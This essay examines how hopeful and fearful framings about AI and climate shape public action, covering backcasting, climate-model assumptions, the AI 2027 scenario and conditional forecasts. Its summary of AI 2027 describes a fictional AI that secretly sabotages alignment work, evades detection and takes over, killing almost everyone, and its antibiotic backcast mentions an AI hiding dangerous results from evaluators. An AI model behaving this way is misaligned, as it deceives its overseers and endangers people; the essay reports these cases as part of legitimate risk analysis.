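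The optimistic message described progress people had already made rather than a good future that depended on further progress, so it was closer to Romer's complacent optimism than to his conditional optimism. Because the main comparison was with the pessimistic message, some of the difference may come from that message motivating people rather than from the optimistic one making them relax.

A 2019 survey by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished "constructive hope" from "false hope" about climate change. According to Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), people with constructive hope agreed that "humanity will rise to the occasion", while people with false hope thought nature would take care of the problem. The survey also distinguished "constructive doubt", which included the belief that most people are unwilling to act, from "fatalistic doubt", which included the belief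 that humans can't affect the climate at all.

In a survey, constructive hope and constructive doubt were both associated with more willingness to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies. False hope and fatalistic doubt, which both give people no reason to act, were associated with less. The survey can't show whether the attitudes or the willingness came first, and people who join a campaign may become hopeful because they meet others who care.

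Geiger et al. (2023) combined the research on hope and climate engagement and found only partial and inconclusive evidence that making people more hopeful makes them do more. They recommended following people for longer and studying activists directly. That seems sensible because hope may matter more for carrying on than for starting. In *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, one interviewee thought people who hear a hopeful message "probably feel less inclined to make changes themselves". Another wanted more good news because hearing only bad news made them think, "why do I keep trying?" Both could be right, since hope may affect people differently, or affect the same person differently at different times.

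### What hopeful messages about AI do

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared hopeful, mixed and fearful accounts of how automation and AI will affect the economy. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictional politician and others read none.

The optimistic politician said that automation and AI "will lead to a better future", and promised that "misplaced fears" wouldn't stop them. This is an example of unconditional boosterism. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. People then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions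 on Change.org. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the petition to protect workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −1.4 (may be chance) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (may be chance) | +0.9 (may be chance) |

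As critics of boosterism fear, the optimistic statement made fewer people want politicians to act and fewer willing to sign a petition to protect workers. The balanced statement made more people want politicians to intervene but fewer willing to sign petitions. Nearly all of that drop was in willingness to sign a petition promoting AI, which fell 3.4 points. The balanced statement therefore reduced enthusiasm for AI without clearly weakening support for safeguards.

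None of the politicians quite expressed conditional optimism. The balanced politician said that good and bad things might happen, but didn't say what the good things depended on. All three also promised to deal with the matter, which left their listeners little to do. These promises can't explain why the statements had different effects, but they may have reduced action in every group.

The effects were also small and brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the statements no longer affected their views on policy. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

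A hopeful message may also raise support for one condition but not for another. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave Americans short texts about AI's benefits or costs for the environment. On scales from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points and shifted preferences towards an AI thermostat by 11. They lowered support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 4 points, though this drop may be due to chance. The negative texts raised support for those rules by 5 points.

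A hopeful message could help if the good outcome depends on people adopting a technology, as British ministers usually say of AI, but it may do nothing or make things slightly worse if the outcome depends on companies accepting limits. The positive texts, which were about saving energy in buildings, even made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, so enthusiasm for one kind of AI can spread to another that needs quite different precautions.

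### Naming the danger

Writers might also leave out alignment for fear that talk of extinction will distract readers from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines.

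In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more throughout. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint of distraction, but the effect vanished in a third experiment with 4,800 people. A hopeful writer can therefore mention alignment without much fear of distracting readers from other conditions. The main results are about beliefs, though, and people can believe in a danger without doing anything about it.

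Warning people about extinction seems to be a poor way to get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans different sets of four messages and asked which was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, reports a similar result from the Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Extinction was the least mobilising of the harms tested, scoring 14 out of 100. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had used the term "mobilization gap" for the distance between worrying about AI and joining a campaign.

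Trippenbach's team, which campaigns on AI risk, measured what people found compelling, but that may not predict what they do. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 test on 350,000 people that compared much the same tones as Trippenbach's team did. People said in surveys that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent messages with pictures of floods and a clear instruction worked better online.

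Extinction may also seem less abstract after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious rewrote its focus-group script to explain a recent AI incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). People in the first round had treated future dangers as conjecture, but those who heard the new script in the second round found them plausible. Focus groups can't show how large or lasting this effect was, but a real incident gives people a reason to believe that a precondition hasn't yet been met.

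Believing in a danger can also change which rules people support more than it changes their own choices. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, parents learned that unrestricted AI tools might weaken children's quantitative skills. Their beliefs changed considerably and their support for collective restrictions rose, but they wanted the tools for their own children as much as before. This makes sense if a parent fears that a child without AI will fall behind classmates who have it. Companies racing to build AGI are in a similar position, so a reader who supports a rule for everyone may be more useful than one who gives up a chatbot.

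### Does pessimism breed denial?

Romer thinks that pessimism leads to denial and apathy, while conditional optimism gets people to work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment that gives some support to the claim about pessimism. People read an article on global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more willing to believe in global warming. They also had more faith that science could solve it, which could inspire scientists but might also lead other people to leave the problem to them.

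The evidence on apathy is less favourable to him. Pessimistic messages motivated people more than optimistic ones in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, and the pessimistic politician increased demand for government action without making people less willing to sign petitions. A review summarised by the Climate Advocacy Lab also found that people who worry about climate change are more willing to act. It recommends combining the threat with feasible solutions, because fear without hope may backfire.

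Romer's distinction between complacent and conditional optimism fits these results better than his contrast between optimism and pessimism. In Marlon's study, both hopeful and doubtful people were willing to act when they thought the outcome depended on what humans did. The flood messages were alarming, but they also included instructions on what to do. Warning people that things will go badly unless they act may work about as well as promising that things will go well if they do, and both may work better than an unconditional prediction, good or bad.

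Testing that would require four texts: a hopeful account and a warning that depend on the same condition, and a version of each that leaves the condition out. Readers could then choose between keeping a small payment and giving it to a group working on the condition, so the study would measure what they do as well as what they intend. It would have to be much larger than the memory experiment proposed earlier. If 45% of readers would normally give, researchers would need about 4,300 people per text, or about 17,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two texts.

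## Does backcasting keep the preconditions in view?

People seem more likely to act on a hopeful account when it includes the steps they have to take. Backcasting is a planning method designed to identify those steps. A group describes a future it wants, then works backwards to the present to see what would have to happen, and in what order, to bring it about.

### From energy forecasts to desired futures

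Backcasting came out of an argument about electricity planning in the 1970s. Planners usually extended past trends, predicted that consumption would rise rapidly, and proposed large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet the demand. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, instead compared two paths the United States might follow over the next 50 years, only one of which resembled federal policy. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, explains that Lovins thought future demand depended mainly on current policy decisions, so planners would do better to describe desirable futures and ask how to reach them. Lovins called this "backwards-looking analysis", and John Robinson gave it its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982).

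Backcasting explores how people could reach a target, whereas forecasting predicts what will happen. Forecasting works best over short periods in stable systems, such as established markets. The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that forecasters rely on dominant trends and so are unlikely to find solutions that break them. He thought backcasting suited complex problems that need major change, especially if the dominant trends are part of the problem and markets can't handle the side effects. People also need enough time to develop real alternatives.

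AI fits most of this description, but the planning period may be too short. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years, whereas a plan for AI in 2035 covers nine years.

*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) describes a version of backcasting that begins by forecasting whether people could reach the goal without structural change. If they could, ordinary planning is enough. Someone who thinks AI will bring a good future on its present course is in effect saying that no structural change is needed, and should be able to explain why.

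### The procedure

Quist lists six steps in Robinson's 1990 version, which a group would carry out roughly as follows:

1. Decide what the study is for.
2. Set goals and targets for the end date, and any limits on how to reach them.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning things that the plan takes as given, such as population growth.
5. Construct a scenario that leads to the goal.
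6. Analyse the scenario's social, economic and environmental effects, and revise it if it turns out to be physically impossible or harmful.

Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, not to produce blueprints. He also pointed out that people can work back from a future they fear to find out how to avoid it.

In the early 1990s, Dutch researchers began to bring companies, officials and campaigners into backcasting. Quist's version of this participatory approach has five steps. The participants study the problem, describe a future they want, work back from it, agree on an agenda, and try to get organisations to carry it out. Kishita and colleagues say that the working-back step includes a "what-how-who analysis", so the participants have to name the people who must act.

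This improves on Robinson's list but lacks its step for exogenous variables. Of the four versions of backcasting that Quist compares, only Robinson's has such a step, and none of the three newer versions that Kishita and colleagues compare has one. A careful group might discuss these variables anyway, but the listed steps don't prompt it to. Without that step, participants can assume that alignment is easy, just as entrants in a worldbuilding contest can. Quist also judged in 2007 that the working-back step was underdeveloped, though this is where participants should discover most of the preconditions.

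New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends a separate exercise before backcasting to identify the range of possible futures. The main aim is to stop people from assuming the future will resemble the present, but the exercise would also give them a chance to notice what they can't control.

### Two antibiotics by 2035

The following backcast is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. The desired state is that by the end of 2035 doctors can prescribe two new antibiotics designed by AI, and that nobody has used the same AI systems to make a biological weapon.

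Suppose that human trials take five years, approval takes one, and production and purchasing take another. The drugs must then enter trials by the end of 2028. Suppose also that each drug has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. Ten drugs would produce two successes on average, but the chance of getting at least two would be only

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62.

For a 90% chance, eighteen drugs have to enter trials. The table starts at the goal and works back to the present.

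| Deadline | What must have happened | Who must act | Evidence of failure | What nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2035 | Hospitals stock two new antibiotics | Manufacturers and health services | No health service has agreed to buy them by the end of 2034 | How fast bacteria become resistant |
| End of 2034 | Regulators have approved both drugs | Drug companies and regulators | Fewer than two drugs have passed their final trials by the end of 2033 | Whether the drugs are safe and effective in people |
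| End of 2028 | Eighteen drugs have entered human trials | Drug companies and university laboratories | Fewer than eighteen have passed animal tests by mid-2028 | How many suitable molecules exist |
| End of 2027 | Companies that make DNA to order screen every order for dangerous sequences | Governments, which make screening compulsory, and the companies | Undercover testers manage to buy a dangerous sequence | Whether some dangerous designs look harmless |
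| Mid-2027 | Independent evaluators can tell when the AI hides a dangerous result | AI companies and government testing institutes | In a test, the AI hides a result and the evaluators miss it | How hard alignment is |
| March 2027 | Funders have committed money for the trials | Governments and charities | No signed agreements by the end of the month | Whether a recession or a war diverts the money |

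In December 2026, the funders would have less than four months left and the laboratories about two years, even though the goal is set for 2035. If the funders miss their deadline, the group has to choose a later date or a smaller goal. A writer who told the same story forwards, starting with an exciting discovery, could easily overlook these deadlines.

Deadlines make less sense for the last column. An AI company can give evaluators access by a certain date, but nobody can promise that they will have found a reliable test by then, so each entry in that column needs a fallback. For example, if the evaluators can't tell when the AI hides a result, the company could restrict it to suggesting molecules and have chemists do all the testing. This might be slower, but it would raise the chance of a good outcome if alignment turns out to be hard.

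A summary could still easily leave out most of the table. "AI will deliver two new antibiotics by 2035" keeps only the first two columns. A better summary would be "Two AI-designed antibiotics could reach patients by 2035 if eighteen enter trials by 2028 and evaluators learn to catch an AI that hides its results." This omits some conditions, but it keeps the hardest task and the most doubtful background variable.

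### What happened after three Dutch projects

People can also draw up a good list of preconditions and then do nothing about them. *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006) describes backcasting as "often weakly linked to policy-making in the present". Quist examined three backcasting projects in the Netherlands five to ten years after they ended to see how much they had achieved.

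One of them, Novel Protein Foods, looked for alternatives to meat in the 1990s. According to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), it involved 30 researchers and nine institutes, and its vision for 2040 was that new protein foods would replace 40% of meat. Another planned farmland that would also serve nature, recreation and water management. The third was about how households could eat more sustainably.

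The protein and farmland projects led to considerable further work in research, business, government and public organisations. The protein project also led companies to invest in developing and launching products. The household project led to very little, although its participants had also produced visions and proposals for what to do next.

Quist found that projects were more likely to lead to further work if senior people in the participating organisations protected them, somebody championed the vision, and participants contributed money as well as time. Having several visions in one project, rather than a single one, made further work less likely. This is a dilemma for anyone planning for AI, because comparing several futures makes it easier to notice what each depends on, but people seem readier to act on one.

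*The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) reports that even the two successful projects had produced only niche activities after five to ten years, and that governments supplied most of the money. That may be reasonable progress towards a goal for 2040, but an AI project with a deadline of 2035 would have very little time left by then.

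The sample was small, with three projects from one country, all about food or farming, and Quist had worked on two of them. There was no comparison group, so companies might have developed meat substitutes without any backcast. Quist measured what people did afterwards, which doesn't show whether they kept the preconditions in mind. A company could develop a meat substitute and forget that the vision also depended on people wanting to eat it.

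### The carbon removal in the climate models

In climate policy, researchers worked back from a target and came to rely on a precondition that many readers of their results apparently didn't notice. They used integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, energy use and the climate. A researcher can set a limit on warming and use the model to look for the cheapest way to stay within it. This resembles backcasting because the researcher starts with the goal and fills in the steps, but it isn't quite backcasting in Robinson's sense because it doesn't require a group to discuss what future it wants.

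Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 scenarios that gave at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Most allowed the world to emit between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 until temperatures peaked. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would use up this allowance in 15 to 30 years.

The scenarios got around this by assuming that people would later take carbon dioxide out of the air. In many of them, the amount removed was about as large as the allowance. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. Growing the plants would typically require one to two times the area of India. In 2016 there was only one large demonstration facility, yet many scenarios had the technology in widespread use as early as 2030.

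The models favoured carbon removal because they often assumed perfect knowledge of future technology and gave less weight to future costs. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in forty years will cost $200. If the model discounts future costs by 5% a year, this counts as 200 / 1.05⁴⁰, or about $28, today. The model would therefore select removal over an emissions cut that costs $30 now, even if nobody knows whether removal will work on that scale.

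The assumption was harder to see because researchers usually reported net emissions, which are emissions minus removals. If people emit 15 billion tonnes in a year and remove 15 billion, the graph shows zero, as it would if they had emitted nothing. Anderson and Peters say this unintentionally hid the scale of removal, and that policymakers and many academics didn't understand how much the models assumed. They cite no survey to support this, but they found carbon removal almost completely absent from discussions of climate policy.

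In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), McLaren and Markusson trace how climate models came to depend on carbon removal. Modelers first included it as a way to make a target cheaper to reach. As emissions kept rising, removing carbon later became almost the only way to make a model meet its target, and burning plants and storing the carbon was easier to model than other methods. McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise of later removal made it easier for politicians to delay, though the scientists may have made it in good faith.

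People can also know about a precondition without anyone taking responsibility for it. Climate Diplomacy's *Countries urged to start bargaining over negative emissions* reports on a later article by Peters and Oliver Geden. By then negotiators knew that the targets required carbon removal, but there had been little discussion of who should lead the effort. A "who must act" column would have exposed this gap.

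### Who was to blame?

Some modellers agreed that carbon removal needed more attention but put the responsibility on policymakers. *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed* (van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged that nearly all 2°C scenarios used carbon removal and that investment in it was small. It warned that without explicit policy decisions soon, the use of carbon removal would "simply be forced on us". On this view, the models had correctly shown what governments would need if they kept delaying. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but not of graphs in which readers couldn't see the removal.

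Klaus Lackner and others objected to calling carbon removal a gamble. In a letter that Geoengineering Monitor (2016) reprinted, they compared it to throwing a life preserver to a drowning person, which is worth doing even if it may fail. They also said there was no evidence that faith in removal had delayed other action, since countries already had a motive to leave emissions cuts to each other. Anderson and Peters replied that scenarios with removal include considerably more fossil fuel use than scenarios without it. This shows that assuming removal affects a model's results, but not that it caused any government to delay, so Lackner's objection still stands.

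The two sides agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Anderson and Peters supported research into carbon removal, and Peters and van Vuuren both co-wrote *Research priorities for negative emissions* (Fuss, Jones and colleagues, 2016). Anderson also didn't oppose backcasting itself, which he had adapted for the electricity industry in 2001.

Anderson and Peters wanted governments to plan on the assumption that carbon removal won't work on a large scale. If governments rely on removal and it works, the world may exceed its temperature goals slightly and temporarily, but if it fails, temperatures could rise towards 4°C. The same reasoning applies to AI. A government that prepares for alignment to be hard may waste some money if it proves easy, but one that prepares only for easy alignment could face a disaster if it proves hard.

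### Backcasts of a future with AI

Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting up to 2022. The main subjects they list include energy, transport, water, food and cities, but not AI. In recent work on AI, people mostly use only parts of the method.

Foresight Institute's 2026 worldbuilding challenge starts with the desired future, as a backcast does. But its judges look for a path that a reader could trace, which is less demanding than asking the entrant to trace it with names and dates. The 2022 contest, with its yearly timeline, came closer to a full backcast, though it still let entrants choose how hard alignment would be.

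The institute's *AI Pathways* is probably the closest thing to a published AI backcast, and its main text includes many of the enabling conditions. Someone who reads only the caveat in the launch post learns that conditions exist, but has to open the scenarios to learn what they are, such as battery prices or limits on autonomous agents.

The summary of "The Open Horizon Network", in the gallery of Foresight's course, includes a precondition, the end of digital monopolies, but doesn't say who brought it about. A reader could mistake it for a detail of the setting, much as a policymaker could look at a graph of net emissions and notice only that the line reaches zero.

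## Do branching scenarios and conditional forecasts do better?

Readers can skip a caveat or mistake a precondition for part of the setting, so some writers and forecasters build the condition into the format. A scenario can branch where somebody makes a decision, to show what follows from each choice. A forecaster can answer a question such as "If governments sign a treaty, how likely is a disaster?", where readers need the condition to understand the answer.

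### Two endings and one decision

The best-known branching AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. Safety researchers find inconclusive evidence of this. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover more than it has reason to.

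A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the leading Chinese project is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor to serve its own goals, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee goes back to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers and switches to systems whose written reasoning people can follow. The researchers align the AI, and the committee gains enormous power, which it uses mostly well.

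This is much more specific than "if everything goes right", because readers learn who has to decide, when, and on what evidence. But the good ending also depends on luck. Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to write a happy ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it would have needed too much cooperation between countries. The committee can race or slow down, and alignment can be easy or hard, but *AI 2027* has endings for only two of these four combinations. Someone who reads both endings might think that slowing down is enough.

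Kokotajlo and his colleagues say the slowdown ending is not their recommendation. They published their recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified deal and spend a decade cautiously solving alignment, as Rodriguez and Cox explain. AXRP's host suggested, and Lifland agreed, that the old ending combined a forecast of what governments would do with hope for luck on alignment, while the new scenario would combine a forecast of technical progress with hope for good government. The new approach is close to what the "easy mode" critic wanted from the 2022 worldbuilding contest.

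### Which ending people reported

Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. Of five short descriptions of the scenario by other people, only Rodriguez and Cox's gives both outcomes, as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The Irish site TechCentral called extinction "one possible outcome". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a scenario in which AI systems seize control and wipe out the human race, and Axios' *First look* (2026) mentioned only "dire outcomes". Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* also gave only the fatal ending, but wrote that "unchecked" AI development led to it, and that word was its only hint that the ending depends on the committee's decision.

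Five descriptions are too few to measure anything. The journalists also had some excuse, since the authors thought the race ending more likely, and a reporter with room for only one sentence was right to choose that ending. But the reporter still left out the decision that readers might want somebody to make differently.

The decision reached at least one important reader, Vice-President Vance, who said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That is roughly the committee's dilemma in the scenario, but the interviewer raised it, so the exchange doesn't show what Vance would have remembered unprompted.

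### How a title became a prediction

The year in the title caused more trouble than the endings. In April 2025, the authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI was 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of existing, were later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in some other year, and the median falls in 2030.

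In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Reporters had also compared the old modal year with newer medians, which exaggerated the delay, and had taken Lifland's settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's. The post gives both men's medians for AGI:

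| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men had moved their medians later, but Kokotajlo's had moved by only two to three years, and his most likely year had hardly changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In a later update, the AI Futures Project found that AI had been advancing at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and shortened its forecasts slightly.

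Some of the confusion came from the AI 2027 team rather than from journalists. *Introducing AI 2027*, one member's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, begins its summary with "we think" but then states that in 2027 coding agents "will finally be good enough" to speed up AI research substantially. The team didn't add a note about modal years to the scenario until November 2025.

They had left out a condition as well. In the later update, they admit that they never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that they didn't. The forecasts now apply only if AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible", so anyone who wants to know when AGI will arrive has to add their own estimate of how much people will slow it down. Professional forecasters took more than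 a year to notice the unstated condition, so it isn't surprising that newspaper readers missed it.

### Five scenarios from nine questions

Three months after *AI 2027*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios vary mainly in how fast AI advances and how many organisations control it. Each has two endings and begins with baseline assumptions. In "The Plateau", bigger models stop bringing much improvement, AI agents struggle with long tasks, companies adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest.

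Readers who can see a scenario's assumptions can compare them with events before reading the story. For example, progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* is hard to reconcile with "The Plateau".

That scenario splits when a company makes one last, enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave, but people get cheap and useful AI and have time to adapt to it. If it succeeds, a rival soon offers a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. People still make choices afterwards, such as whether to publish the model, but nobody can choose whether the training run works. The successful run is also hard to reconcile with the baseline assumption that AI has hit a "hard ceiling", so a reader who trusted the list of assumptions would not expect that ending.

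The think tank's method made important conditions harder to forget. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether anybody knows a reliable way to align AI that is too advanced for people to check. Because the team had to write down an answer, it couldn't assume easy alignment without noticing. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team removed the sets it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

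The published scenarios don't indicate how probable each future is, however. The team left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for helping officials prepare, but it removes one of the more hopeful possibilities, so the number of good and bad endings reflects only what the team found worth discussing.

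### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have had longer to learn how readers use a set of scenarios. Before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report of 2013–14, modellers agreed on four pathways for greenhouse gases. They named each after the extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100, so the highest, RCP8.5, refers to 8.5 watts per square metre. It describes a world with no climate policy and very high demand for fossil fuels.

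Glen Peters, who had drawn attention to the hidden carbon removal, also objected to how people used RCP8.5. In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (Nature, 2020), he and Zeke Hausfather wrote that researchers had intended the scenario to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but many scientists, policymakers and journalists had presented it as the probable result of carrying on as before. The scenario leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100 and generally requires coal use to increase fivefold by then. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C.

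RCP8.5 was near the top of a wide range of scenarios without climate policy. Because it was the only one of the four RCPs with no climate policy, readers could easily assume that it showed what would happen without one. They were right that it assumed no climate policy, but they overlooked its other assumptions, such as heavy coal use. Readers of *AI 2027* could similarly take the race ending as what follows whenever nobody slows down, though it also depends on alignment being hard.

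Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later in 2020, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of it, and argued that it remained the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how the paper counted land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway. Others defend RCP8.5 because a strong signal is easier to study in a climate model, or because warming might release more carbon from soils and permafrost than expected.

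These are good reasons to study RCP8.5, especially for anyone who has to plan for the worst, but much weaker reasons to call it "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to label the pathway as an unlikely worst case and show more plausible futures beside it, not to abandon it.

### Putting a number on the "if"

A conditional forecast replaces vague words such as "unlikely" with a number. Forecasters usually answer a pair of questions, such as how likely an AI disaster is by 2035 if the major powers sign a treaty limiting AI, and how likely it is if they don't. The organisers cancel the question whose condition isn't met and score only the other.

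Readers can easily mistake the answers for measurements of what the treaty would do. In an example with invented numbers, AI has a 30% chance of being very dangerous and is otherwise only slightly dangerous, and governments are more likely to sign if they see signs of danger.

| | Very dangerous (30%) | Slightly dangerous (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster with a treaty | 20% | 2% |
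| Chance of disaster without one | 30% | 3% |

In both columns the treaty cuts the risk by a third. But a forecaster who doesn't know which column is true has to average over them:

P(disaster | treaty) = (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.15

P(disaster | no treaty) = (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.03) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07

If governments mostly sign a treaty when the danger is real, disaster can be twice as likely with the treaty as without it, even though the treaty makes everybody safer. A legislator who took accurate conditional forecasts as advice would then vote against it. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters about each level of danger separately, or about what would happen if a coin toss decided whether governments signed.

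Such a forecast is still useful as a warning. In the example, the overall chance of disaster is about 9%, and news of a treaty should raise a reader's estimate to 15%. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", which connect nearer events to a distant outcome such as an AI catastrophe. It assessed questions by their value of information, which is high, roughly, if the answer would change people's forecasts a lot. This measure helps people decide what to watch, but an event that is a good warning sign may be useless as a policy.

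Forecasters have also tried to compare policies directly. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for a project called AI Pathways, which is unrelated to Foresight Institute's scenarios of the same name. About 20 experts and professional forecasters considered four possible worlds in 2030 and which American policies might lead towards the better ones. On hardware policy, they compared two forecasts of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, 51% and 68%. Policymakers can debate that 17-point difference, but only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. The number of developers is also only an indirect measure of safety.

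### The questions about AI Pathways

Metaculus returned to the subject in 2025, when it published questions to accompany Foresight's Tool AI and d/acc scenarios. According to the Foresight Institute, the questions cover key milestones in each future. Neither Metaculus's launch post nor Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out* lists the questions or includes a forecast, so readers of the announcements don't learn how likely any milestone is. The $5,000 in prizes was for the eight contributors with the best comments, not the most accurate forecasts. This may have produced better criticism of the scenarios, which is what Foresight wanted.

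A forecast about a milestone estimates how likely one step is. If the milestone is a precondition, the forecast estimates P(C), which most hopeful scenarios leave out. It doesn't show how good the future would be once people had reached the milestone. Readers also can't multiply several such forecasts to get the chance of the whole scenario, because the milestones probably depend on each other. For instance, cheap batteries would make local power networks more likely.

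The main doubt about the Tool AI scenario is whether limited tools are enough. Forecasters could address it by estimating, for example, how likely a given number of AI-designed drugs is to win approval by 2035 if the leading countries restrict autonomous agents, and how likely it is if they don't. But if forecasters thought the restriction unlikely, they would have little reason to work hard on the first question, because the organisers would probably cancel that question.
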